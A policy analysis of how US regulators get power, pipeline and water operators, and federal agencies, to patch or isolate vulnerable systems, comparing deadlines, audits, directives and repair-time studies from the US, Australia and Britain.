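Isolation means that engineers can't check a remote pumping station from their desks, and the equipment's maker can't diagnose a fault without sending someone. The separation is also rarely complete, since technicians plug in laptops and managers want production data on office computers. An intruder who gets in may find flaws that have gone unpatched for years.

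### The power industry's 35-day rule

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the high-voltage grid. It has certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, to write and enforce standards that FERC approves. FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008, according to its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

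The standards generally cover equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more and leave out the local lines that carry electricity to homes. Companies classify their control systems as high, medium or low impact according to how much harm losing them would do to the grid.

The patching rule in NERC's *CIP-007-6* covers only high- and medium-impact systems and the equipment that protects them. At least once every 35 days, a company must check for new security patches and decide which ones apply to its systems. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan to protect the system some other way.

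A patch released just after one check can wait 35 days for the next check and another 35 to be installed, or 70 days in all. Attackers needed only 11 days in the GeoServer case.

A company can take longer than 70 days to make a repair if it writes a plan, because it chooses the completion date and its own senior manager can approve an extension. This helps a plant that can't shut down until spring. The plan also gives an auditor a date to check, although the company could keep postponing it.

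The rule covers only flaws that a company learns about through a patch, according to *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that monitor power companies. A zero-day with no patch doesn't start the 35-day clock, and neither does a flaw in a product whose maker has stopped issuing patches.

A commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, makes the opposite complaint, that the rule demands too much. Companies must evaluate every security patch for every product on the protected network, however small the risk, and he considers the cost huge for the security it provides. Both complaints are fair, because the rule allows too much time for the few flaws that attackers will use within days and requires too much work on the many they will ignore. CISA dealt with the same problem in June 2026 by sorting flaws by risk, but *Security Patch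 Management*, from the Texas regional body Texas RE, was still explaining the 35-day steps to companies in 2026.

In January 2026, Soo Jin Kim, a vice president at NERC, acknowledged that the industry's operating environment "is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", according to the American Public Power Association. One concern is a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems at once. FERC cited this risk in March 2026 when it approved a stricter standard for those systems in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

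### What the grid audits found

FERC's staff have audited several power companies' cybersecurity every year since fiscal year 2016. In 2025 they found that most of the companies' protections met the requirements, but possible violations and security risks remained.

A company that wrongly rates a control centre as low impact won't apply the patching rule's 35-day steps to it. A centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one grid counts as medium impact, and the total must include small generators, which some companies had left out. The auditors had come across companies running more than 500 small generators with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, enough to matter to the grid.

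The next year's report described similar errors, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Some owners of new solar, wind or battery plants sold power before registering with NERC or rating their systems, and one ran above the threshold for more than a year before registering. In other cases, an outside company controlled several generators' plants from one place, and each generator had rated itself low-impact even though the plants together met the medium-impact threshold.

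None of the main lessons in either year concerned the patching rule. Companies may be following it, or FERC's staff may have had more pressing things to report. The audits are confidential, and the summaries name nobody and give no repair times, so outsiders can't compare how quickly power companies and federal agencies make repairs.

### Alerts that require an answer

NERC can also question the whole industry at short notice. NERC's *About Alerts* describes three levels of alert. An advisory only informs companies, and a recommendation requires them to reply. An "essential action" also requires a reply, and NERC's board must approve it before it goes out.

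CISA's order to disconnect Orion after the SolarWinds break-ins bound only federal agencies, so NERC sent utilities an alert. NERC issued it on 22 December 2020, nine days after CISA's order, and asked for answers by 5 January, according to CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor*. It asked whether utilities ran the affected software on their office or control networks, and requested any forensic data they had.

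CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says* reported that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities that shared data had installed the tainted SolarWinds software. A minority of them ran it on control networks, where an intruder could have done far more harm than by reading email. The overwhelming majority saw no sign that the back door had contacted the intruders' servers.

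These were the utilities' own reports, and a utility with poor logs could have missed the signs. Security specialists told Utility Dive that it was too early to rule out hidden access. But NERC obtained a count of affected organisations together with the number that had answered, which CISA did not publish for Log4j.

Even NERC's highest-level alert, an "essential action", can't force companies to make repairs. In May 2026 NERC issued one on the risks that data centres and other large computing loads pose to the grid. Companies had to acknowledge it within days and answer 33 questions by August. They face no penalty if they don't carry out its seven recommended actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

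NERC's alerts and CISA's directives are therefore more alike than they seem. CISA can't fine an agency for ignoring a directive, and NERC can't fine a company for ignoring an alert's advice, but both the agency and the company have to account for what they have done.

### The Energy Secretary's emergency power

Congress gave the federal government a stronger power over the grid for extreme cases in 2015, the same year it created CISA's emergency directives. The procedures are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018).

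The Secretary of Energy can order any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure to take whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. This power is broad enough to cover disconnecting a hacked system. The President must first declare a grid security emergency in writing. The cause can be a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm.

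An order expires after 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President makes a new written determination. The Energy Department can require a detailed account of how a company complied and take enforcement action if it did not. Before issuing an order, the department tries to consult the industry and other governments, including Canada's and Mexico's, as far as time allows.

The companies get two protections in return. If obeying an order makes a company break a reliability standard, the department won't treat that as a violation unless the company was grossly negligent. The Federal Power Act also provides for companies to recover substantial costs that they reasonably incurred and can't otherwise recoup. The Energy Department dropped its own clause on costs because it thought the Act was detailed enough (Federal Register, 2018).

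CISA's orders come with neither protection, though agencies may not need them because Congress funds their work. A private company that shuts down a substation on government orders has more to worry about, including customers who lose power and regulators who want an explanation.

This authority is poorly suited to routine flaws because it requires a presidential declaration. A President is unlikely to declare a grid emergency over each new entry on the KEV list, and the 15-day limit wouldn't leave time to replace old equipment.

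The Secretary also has an older authority that needs no declaration by the President. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, it allows almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. Because it concerns generation and delivery, it would be more useful for maintaining the electricity supply while a hacked plant is offline than for getting the plant's software patched.

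### Pipeline orders after Colonial

In May 2021 criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware. Colonial's pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut it down for about five days as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and many filling stations ran out. The criminals had used a stolen password to log in to an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity.

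The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines, but by the end of May it had issued a compulsory directive that required operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. Operators also had to identify gaps and plan how and when to close them, according to a later notice in the Federal Register. A second directive, issued on 19 July, required specific protective measures.

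TSA could move this fast because the law lets it issue a security directive without the usual public consultation when it has to act immediately. The directive lapses unless a separate board ratifies it within 90 days. The board ratified the July directive on 17 August, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive*. The orders bind only the operators that TSA has told they are critical, about a hundred companies.

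Operators objected strongly to the July directive. The backlash forced TSA to give companies' security staff more flexibility, according to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*. A fixed list of measures is awkward for control systems. For example, a rule requiring every device to lock out a user after five wrong passwords would make sense for an office computer, but it could lock an operator out of a pump station during a leak, and some old controllers have no passwords.

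In July 2022 TSA reissued the directive with "performance-based" measures, which set the result and let the company choose the method (TSA, 2022). Each operator writes an implementation plan that TSA must approve. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), plans under the current series must identify critical systems, divide the network into separate parts, control access and monitor continuously for intruders.

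TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) also requires operators to patch critical systems on a schedule based on risk and give priority to flaws on CISA's KEV list. If a patch would severely disrupt operations, the operator must explain how and when it will otherwise protect the system. Some private companies are therefore legally required to use CISA's list, though its due dates don't apply to them.

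### What the pipeline orders tested

The pipeline directives are the closest thing to a test of CISA-style orders on private firms. They show that the government can impose such orders within weeks if Congress has already given it the power. But it took a year before operators could work with the second directive, partly because TSA had written it in ten weeks, soon after a crisis.

TSA's pipeline directives are a weaker test of speed than CISA's emergency directives, which each deal with one product and require a few specific steps, such as disconnecting Orion or updating a Cisco firewall. TSA's July directive prescribed how companies should protect whole networks, which vary much more. The objections to it don't show that pipeline operators would refuse to unplug a named device within two days, because TSA's rules didn't require that.

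The directives might also not have prevented the Colonial attack if they had focused on patches, since the intruders got in with a password. Their requirements on access and network separation are more relevant. A company confident that ransomware can't spread from its billing computers to its pumps has less reason to shut down its pipeline.

TSA can inspect operators' systems and test their security equipment, and it reviews their security practices in person. The results and the operators' plans are mostly confidential. As with the power companies, the public can't tell whether the orders led to faster repairs, though TSA has a way to find out.

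The orders were meant to be temporary, with each version lasting about a year, but TSA has kept renewing and revising them. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. In January 2026, four and a half years after the July directive, it was still seeking approval to collect information under the temporary series, according to its *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*. Companies deciding whether to buy equipment that will last 20 years have therefore had to rely on rules that expire after about a year.

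### The water memorandum

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. Local governments own many of them. The EPA sets drinking-water standards, but nearly every state enforces them itself and inspects the systems every few years. These inspections are called sanitary surveys.

On 3 March 2023 the EPA told the states in a memorandum that regulations already required sanitary surveys of public water systems to cover the cybersecurity of control systems. It presented this as an interpretation of existing rules, so it did not hold the public consultation that a new rule requires.

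Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court in April. They argued that it was a new rule in disguise, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, also sued. The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July. The EPA withdrew it in October because of the litigation, Fox (2023) told state officials in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. The court therefore never made a final ruling on the states' argument.

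The water associations had practical objections too. AWWA warned that the public notification requirements for sanitary surveys could reveal a utility's weak points to attackers. The EPA could have prevented this by letting states keep the details secret. AWWA also said state regulators lacked the expertise and money to judge cybersecurity. The shortage of expertise is harder to solve, since an inspector trained to check chlorine levels can't easily assess a firewall.

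The memorandum would have done little to speed up repairs even if it had survived. An inspector who comes every three years can check whether a utility has a routine for installing patches, but a flaw disclosed the week after a visit could go unpatched until the next inspection.

Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated the law's basic requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment, and some had one login for all staff.

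The EPA didn't pick those systems at random, and a missing section in a risk assessment is less serious than a default password. Still, the figure suggests that many utilities hadn't finished the paperwork, let alone prepared to fix a flaw within days. The law sets no patching deadline and doesn't cover most water systems because they are too small.

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA can also issue emergency orders when an attack threatens people's health and state and local authorities have not acted. Like the Energy Secretary's power, this power is better suited to a crisis at one plant than to a flaw that thousands of plants share.

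### Exposed controllers

Attackers can sometimes reach a water plant's controls without exploiting a software flaw. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was reachable from the internet and protected by a default password. Staff switched to manual operation.

Attackers were still exploiting programmable logic controllers in several infrastructure sectors in spring 2026, when CISA published an advisory on the attacks, according to *Main Articles* (2026) from Texas RE, the Texas grid body. A patch deadline does not fix a default password. An owner who knows that a controller is exposed can take it off the internet and change the password in minutes.

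CISA can warn the owners of exposed devices, but a water utility is as free as a town to ignore the warning.

### Planning to run alone

On 5 May 2026 CISA announced CI Fortify, a programme of advice for infrastructure operators centred on isolation. It asks water plants, power companies, pipeline operators and others to prepare to work for weeks or months without their suppliers, telephone links, office networks or cloud services, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that operators should also assume intruders may already be inside their control systems.

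To prepare, according to ExecutiveGov, an operator decides which customers and services matter most, works out which control systems they depend on and plans how to keep those systems running in isolation. It also documents its systems, backs up their files and practises restoring them. *CI Fortify* (2026), published in July by CISA, the FBI and foreign partners led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives more detailed instructions on how to isolate control systems during an attack or a period of heightened threat.

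This advice works better against fast attacks than a patching deadline does. An operator that has rehearsed can cut the link to its office network in minutes, without waiting for a patch, a test or a maintenance shutdown. It can also do so on a warning, before anyone has identified the flaw. An operator that can't keep running safely while its business computers are down may have to stop operating, as Colonial did.

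Siemens Energy, an equipment maker, argues in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities need months to recover. The company benefits when utilities worry about this, and the 15 minutes is the time to break in, not to damage a turbine. But an operator without backups or spare parts could well need months to rebuild dozens of controllers, some of them no longer sold.

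Isolation is harder than it was 20 years ago because operators have moved monitoring and maintenance to suppliers and cloud services. FERC's auditors found in 2026 that AI tools were increasingly embedded in the grid's regulated networks, generally with controls on their access. Isolation would disable any tool that depends on a supplier's servers, just as staff had to run the system by hand.

CI Fortify is not binding, but Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to compare operators with it after an incident. That prospect could influence a large power company with lawyers and insurers, while a village water system with one part-time operator is less likely to have heard of CI Fortify.

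### What an order needs

The three industries differ in most of the things that might make an order effective.

| | Power | Pipelines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give orders | FERC and NERC; the Energy Secretary in a declared emergency | TSA | The EPA, mostly through the states |
| Organisations covered | About 1,500 answered NERC on SolarWinds | About 100 | About 50,000 |
| Limit for patches | Two 35-day steps, then a plan | The operator's own schedule, KEV flaws first | None |
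| Outside checks on cybersecurity | Audits and fines | Approved plans and inspections | Some federal inspections; no federal duty for states to check |

Clear legal authority mattered most in the first months. TSA issued its orders under a power that Congress had written for emergencies, and they remained in force, with changes, despite the industry's objections. The EPA relied on a broad reading of an old rule, and a court suspended the resulting policy within five months.

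A regulator can follow up more closely with fewer organisations. TSA can read a hundred plans and discuss them with the companies. If one official needed two days to review each plan, a hundred would take about a working year and 50,000 would take nearly 400 years.

Inspection gives a regulator some protection against the kind of misreporting that followed CISA's Cisco order, when agencies marked vulnerable firewalls as patched. The power audits also show the limits of inspection, because a company that misjudges which systems the rules cover may not realise it has anything to report.

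Cost recovery is the largest practical difference between the sectors. A power company can usually ask its regulator to let it charge customers for security work the standards require. At the rate HHS uses for hospitals, one security analyst costs about $250,000 a year. That is 25 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but $250 per household for a water system with 1,000 households. Whatever the law required, small systems would need to share an analyst or get outside money.

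These conditions tend to occur together, so comparing three industries can't show which condition matters most. Power companies have clear rules, regular audits and customers who can pay, while small water systems mostly have none of these. Pipelines are the most useful comparison because their operators were few, large and plainly subject to TSA's authority, yet still resisted its first detailed rules. An emergency order to pipeline operators would probably work best if it named a product, allowed them to isolate it instead of patching it, and let them choose how to comply safely.

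## What predicts fast repair

The table compares thirteen attempts since 2015 to get organisations to repair or shield their systems.

| Case | Action demanded | Time allowed | Who checked | Result | Attackers already inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws, 2015–19 | Patch internet-facing systems | 30 days | DHS, by scanning | 69% fixed in time | Unknown |
| Network devices, 2016 | Apply a list of fixes | 45 days | Agencies themselves | About half done after six months | Unknown |
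| Orion servers, 2020 | Disconnect | At once | Agencies themselves | Offline within 72 hours at agencies that reported having them | Yes, at nine agencies |
| Orion intruders, 2021 | Find and evict | 12 weeks | CISA, from agencies' reports | Not clearly finished a month after the deadline | Yes |
| Exchange, 2021 | Check for intruders, then patch or disconnect | 2 days | Agencies, later with Microsoft's tools | All 23 large agencies reported finishing | Attacks under way for two months |
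| Log4j, 2021 | Find, then patch, shield or remove | 6 days | Agencies themselves | "Thousands" fixed, total unknown | Attacks under way; one known break-in later |
| Listed flaws at the IRS, 2022 | Isolate 1,001 machines | 2 weeks | Treasury's watchdog | 97% isolated in four business days | Unknown |
| Listed flaws at Interior, 2023 | Patch | Usually 2–3 weeks | Inspector general | 4,634 flaws at least a year overdue | Unknown |
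| Ransomware warnings, 2023 | None compulsory | None | CISA, by scanning | 49% fixed or shielded | Unknown |
| Ivanti gateways, 2024 | Disconnect | 2 days | No published check | No published count | Yes, at CISA itself |
| Cloud settings, 2024–25 | Apply every mandatory setting | 6 months | Inspector general | 14 of 102 agencies finished in time | Unknown |
| Cisco firewalls, 2025 | Copy memory, then update | 1 day | CISA, from agencies' data | Some "patched" firewalls still vulnerable | Yes, at several agencies |
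| FBI personnel site, 2026 | Apply the vendor's workaround | 3 days, if the flaw was Oracle's June one | Nobody, as far as is known | Patch apparently missing in September | Unknown |

Agencies acted fastest when they only had to take a machine off the network. But the thirteen cases differ in several other ways and are too few to separate the causes. Studies of thousands of organisations help with this, although the companies that run them also sell security products.

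### Federal agencies and everyone else

Bitsight, which sells ratings of how well organisations protect themselves, scanned the internet-facing systems of about 1.4 million organisations in 2023. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses those scans to estimate how long owners took to fix flaws on CISA's KEV list. It uses survival analysis, a method from medical research that includes patients who are still ill when a study ends, so flaws that nobody has fixed yet also affect the estimate.

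Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed only 53.6% in time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

The orders may not explain the whole gap. Edwards compared agencies with all other organisations, not just those of similar size, and found that organisations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster. Federal agencies also had CISA's scan reports and shared monitoring tools. But his "government" category, which mixes federal agencies with state and local bodies, was among the slower sectors, as one would expect if the orders helped only the agencies they bind.

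Bitsight could detect only 195 of the listed flaws, about a fifth of the list, and it began looking for some of them late. It started looking for one Exchange flaw from 2020 in September 2023, when only neglected servers still had it, so none of the repairs it saw met the deadline. Late starts like this lower the on-time figures for both agencies and others, though perhaps not equally.

### More machines to fix

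Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts the median time to fully fix a listed flaw at 43 days. Qualys supplied the repair records and sells software that automates patching. Its own article, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days.

Both figures can be right if they measure different things. Suppose an organisation has 100 machines with the same flaw, fixes most of them within nine days and reaches the last one on day 43. The typical repair took nine days or less, but the organisation was exposed for about six weeks. Abbasi's other figures also show that the last repairs are slow. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines were still unfixed in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024.

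Abbasi blames the volume of work. The number of machine-and-flaw pairs in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025, organisations fixed 63.7 million of them before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before, but the share they fixed that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. The growth overstates the increase in each organisation's workload, because Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) attributes a similar rise in closed flaws partly to its data covering more organisations. Verizon's count is a better measure of that workload, and it shows that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, CyberScoop reported.

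Qualys concludes that manual repair has reached a ceiling, because 63% of critical listed flaws were still open after a week in 2025, up from 56% in 2022. According to runZero's *Beyond bugs*, Verizon's researchers suggest a similar limit, a "speed of light" for repair, and found that organisations at their best fix only 30–40% of cases in the first week. Qualys and runZero both sell tools for this problem.

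The ceiling is probably real for routine patching, but within four business days the IRS isolated 97% of the machines it was asked to isolate. An organisation that can isolate a machine quickly has more time to patch it.

### Australia's 48 hours

Australia's deadline for its government is even shorter than CISA's. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes eight groups of protective measures called the Essential Eight. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* requires organisations to patch or shield internet-facing systems within 48 hours of a fix's release if the vendor rates the flaw critical or working attack code exists. Organisations must also search for unknown machines at least every two weeks and scan their online services daily.

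The deadline is counted from the day the vendor releases the fix, so nobody has to wait for proof of an attack. In the GeoServer case of 2024, a limit of two days after release would have expired nine days before the attackers reached the agency's first server. ASD (2023) tightened the rule after assessing how quickly attackers exploit new flaws.

The best-known result comes from ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), which found that only 22% of government bodies had reached the required level, Maturity Level 2, on all eight groups. That was up from 15% a year earlier but below the 25% of 2023, before ASD made the requirements harder. The 22% figure is a poor measure of compliance with the 48-hour rule, because a body's overall score equals that of its weakest group. For example, only 34% reached the level for login checks. It also includes bodies that the government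 encourages but does not require to comply.

Over two years, the share of bodies at the required level for patching rose from 44% to 56% for applications and from 46% to 62% for operating systems. A body can fall short for reasons other than slow patching, such as scanning too rarely, so the share that meets the 48-hour limit may be higher.

It may also be lower, because most of the data come from the bodies' own survey answers. The country's auditors once checked 18 bodies, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. Five had rated themselves as meeting an earlier standard, but the auditors found adequate evidence for only one of the five. In New South Wales, the state office that collects similar ratings had not audited any of them, according to iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*. Patching scores rose after ASD tightened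 the rules, which could mean that agencies sped up or that they are still overrating themselves.

### Britain's central scanner

Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously runs external scans of about 6,000 public bodies, including health service organisations, for around 1,000 types of flaw. It alerts the organisation responsible, explains the repair and tracks the flaw until someone fixes it. The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires government organisations to let the service scan them, but only recommends that they name a contact to act on the findings.

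In February 2026 the government published before-and-after figures in the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*.

| Type of flaw | Median days to fix, before | Median days to fix, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-related | 50 | 8 | −84% |
| Other | 53 | 32 | −40% |

The 84% in the headline applies only to domain-related flaws, which are mistakes in the records that connect a website's name to its address. Attackers can use these mistakes to send visitors to a fake site. The service also cut the backlog of critical domain flaws by 75%.

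The government published its own figures to promote the service. It says the times run from alert to repair, but it also says in the same announcement that a domain flaw could previously go unnoticed for nearly two months, so it is unclear what the "before" figures measure. If they include time before anyone noticed the flaw, the comparison exaggerates how much faster people now make repairs. The service also resolves only about 400 confirmed flaws a month, or one for every 15 bodies it scans.

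Even the improved times are far longer than the American and Australian deadlines. But lowering a median that includes the slow bodies is harder than setting a deadline, and Britain did it without ordering repairs by a set date.

### Outside scans

The American cases also suggest that scanning speeds repair, but less clearly. Agencies fixed the critical flaws that DHS could see from outside much faster than the network devices of 2016, which nobody outside was checking. However, the devices were also harder to repair.

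Two cases suggest that outside detection is not enough for fast repair. Agencies missed the 30-day limit for most of the serious weaknesses that DHS reviewers found in their most important systems. Owners who received CISA's ransomware warnings left about half of the devices unrepaired, even though CISA rescanned them.

Orion went offline quickly without any outside check. Scans seem to help most by listing the specific machines to repair. They also make the results more credible, which matters even if they don't speed up repairs.

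### A complete inventory

Log4j is the best evidence that inventories predict fast repair. The Interior Department offers further support, since the three bureaus with extra monitoring tools had few old flaws for their size.

An inventory did not help the IRS with its tax-filing servers, because the agency chose to keep them running. An agency must know about a machine to repair it, but may still leave it unrepaired. An inventory probably matters mainly for the last few machines to be repaired, which a median repair time can hide. Edwards suggests that larger organisations repair faster because they can see more of their systems, but he did not measure that.

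### A simple action

Britain's figures offer the clearest comparison because the same service scanned the same bodies, and the two kinds of flaw started with nearly equal repair times, 50 and 53 days. Repair times then fell to 8 days for domain flaws but only to 32 for the others. This could be because a domain record can often be corrected in minutes, without restarting a server or testing an application. The government may also have pushed harder on domain flaws, since it began with them.

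Equipment that carries network traffic is among the slowest to be fixed. Qualys studied 52 well-known flaws for which it had complete attack timelines. The median time to fix one in the software of Cisco's routers and switches was 232 days, and an F5 flaw took 231. Restarting such a device can cut off everyone who connects through it. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, found that the education, energy and utilities, and shipping and transport sectors took longest to fix a 2024 Cisco firewall flaw that had a seven-day federal deadline. Utilities have good reason to avoid restarts because they need to keep plants running, but that doesn't explain why schools and universities were slow.

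The federal cases fit the same pattern. During the same emergency, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion and to evict intruders. Agencies disconnected Orion within days but took months to evict the intruders. The main exception is the FBI's personnel site. If the missed patch was the PeopleSoft one, Oracle had offered an easy workaround, and it is unclear whether anyone applied it.

### One flaw or many

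An order about one named product gives everyone the same instructions and makes it easy to ask whether the work is finished. All 23 large agencies reported dealing with Exchange, while only 14 of 102 applied all the mandatory cloud settings on time. Much of that difference arises because the cloud figure counts only agencies that got every setting right. If an agency has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 settings right, and the chances are independent, its chance of getting all of them right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

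Verizon's results also suggest that the number of flaws affects how many get repaired. In the year when the median organisation had about 50% more listed flaws to fix, organisations completely fixed a smaller share of them.

Naming a product isn't always enough to get it fixed quickly, though. The 2016 directive covered a short list of devices and took more than two years to complete. In 2025, agencies knew which Cisco firewalls CISA meant, and some still installed the wrong version.

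### Shorter deadlines

Edwards found that organisations generally fixed flaws with shorter CISA deadlines sooner. Most of these organisations were not bound by the deadlines, so the deadlines can't explain all of the difference. Flaws with one-week deadlines were nearly twice as likely to feature in ransomware attacks, and owners had their own reasons to fix those quickly. Flaws with six-month deadlines were an exception to the pattern. Most of them were old, and routine updates had probably fixed many.

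In the best years of the 2015 directive, agencies finished most repairs well before the 30-day limit, so the limit seems to have mattered mainly for slow repairs, where CISA could ask for an explanation. A shorter limit lets CISA ask sooner, but it does little for an agency that has to buy new equipment, as the 2016 order showed.

Australia has set a very short deadline but has not shown that its agencies meet it. Britain's repair times are much longer than that deadline, but they are more informative to its government because it measured them.

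### Staff and money

The government shutdown of 2018–19 is the closest thing to an experiment on staffing. The orders and scans stayed the same, but agencies fixed a much smaller share of critical flaws on time. This shows that removing staff slows repairs, but it doesn't show that adding staff to a normally staffed agency speeds them up.

Money matters most when equipment is old. In ASD's survey, 59% of Australian government bodies said that old technology had affected their ability to meet the Essential Eight. The main reasons they most often gave for keeping it were that they lacked dedicated funding or a workable replacement. More technicians would not help much with either problem. At the department that runs the Australian parliament's network, auditors found seven of the eight groups of measures below the required level, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential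 Eight*. High turnover among technology staff had made it harder to manage the risks.

Abbasi argues that no additional spending on staff, tools or process can close the gap. His data don't test this, because they don't compare organisations that hired more people with similar ones that didn't. The Department of Veterans Affairs is better evidence that size is not enough, because it is large and an auditor still found its handling of vulnerabilities deficient.

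### Someone in charge

CISA addresses its directives to the head of each agency, and the Orion order required each department's chief information officer to confirm the disconnection. Every agency therefore had an accountable official, including those that did badly, so the federal cases can't show how much difference having one makes.

Responsibility for particular machines is clearer in some places than in others. The Interior Department's Office of the Secretary had a disproportionate share of old flaws, and two offices there were unsure which machines each owned. Nearly all cloud providers answered FedRAMP's messages once they could lose their certification for not responding, though repairs may not have improved as much.

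There is less evidence that punishment speeds up repairs. Nobody has published repair times from before and after the dismissals at FEMA or the removal of the FBI's contractor. Fear of dismissal could make staff slower to admit they have missed a deadline.

### What else could explain the results

Emergencies speed up repairs even where nobody orders them. Edwards estimated that organisations, most of which had no duty to follow CISA's list, fixed half of the flaws on it within 174 days and half of the unlisted ones within 621. Severity explains part of this gap, because the list contains more critical flaws. For medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference. Organisations fixed listed flaws known to be used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed ones. Private owners of PHP sites also hurried to make repairs in October 2026.

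News coverage, vendors' warnings and CISA's orders usually arrive within a few days of each other, so an agency that acts quickly may be responding to any of them. Federal agencies also differ from other organisations in size, monitoring and funding, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of all these differences together.

CISA's new deadline table could help separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the danger itself. When an unlisted flaw gives attackers total control of an exposed server, agencies have three days to fix it if attackers can automate the attack and 14 if they can't. Private owners have no federal deadline in either case. If agencies fix the flaws that allow automated attacks nine days sooner than the others, and private owners fix them five days sooner, the danger probably accounts for about five of the agencies' nine days and the deadline for the other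 four. A company that scans both groups, as Bitsight does, could calculate this from its own records.

It would still measure only the repairs that scanners can see. Neither a repair nor a report of compliance shows that an intruder has gone. Agencies were quickest with Orion, but by then the intruders had been inside some networks for months. In seven of the thirteen cases, it is not known whether attackers were already inside when the repairs were due, so a fast repair in those cases doesn't show that the agency was safe.

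The cases are also limited to those that auditors, reporters or investigators wrote about. Agencies that patched on time, or whose intruders nobody has found, rarely get coverage.

### Insurers

Insurers can pressure companies, hospitals and towns that CISA has no power to order. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, wrote two days after Directive 26-04 that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, often refer to government benchmarks. Their application forms already ask about patching speed, and a three-day standard would let them ask a clearer question. This was a forecast, and it will take at least one round of renewals to see whether insurers use the standard.

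Insurers have a financial reason to care about the same flaws as CISA. Rosanes cites a report that traced nearly three in four ransomware attacks in 2025 to virtual private networks, the kind of remote-access system Ivanti's gateways provide. A single type of device accounted for almost half of all ransomware claims. An insurer could get much of the benefit by asking about a few products, without adopting CISA's whole table.

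The average claim rose 16% to $508,000. If prompt patching cut a client's chance of such a claim from 2% to 1% a year, the insurer would save an average of $5,080 a year, which it could share with the client as a discount. At the rate HHS uses for hospitals, the full saving would pay for about 42 hours of a security analyst's time. Such a discount could persuade a company to turn on automatic updates or replace an old gateway, but not to keep someone on duty every weekend.

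An application form is another self-report, and most clients fill one in only once a year. An insurer can use it to ask whether a company has a three-day repair policy, but the answer can't show whether the company met it last month. A client has some reason to be honest, because a false answer may give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. An insurer that scans its clients' systems during the year could learn more, though like CISA it would see only the machines exposed to the internet.

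Insurers can also decline a bad risk, which CISA cannot do. A town that can't patch its gateway may face a higher premium or get no cover. Unless the insurer helps with the repair, the gateway stays vulnerable and the town has less money to recover from an attack.
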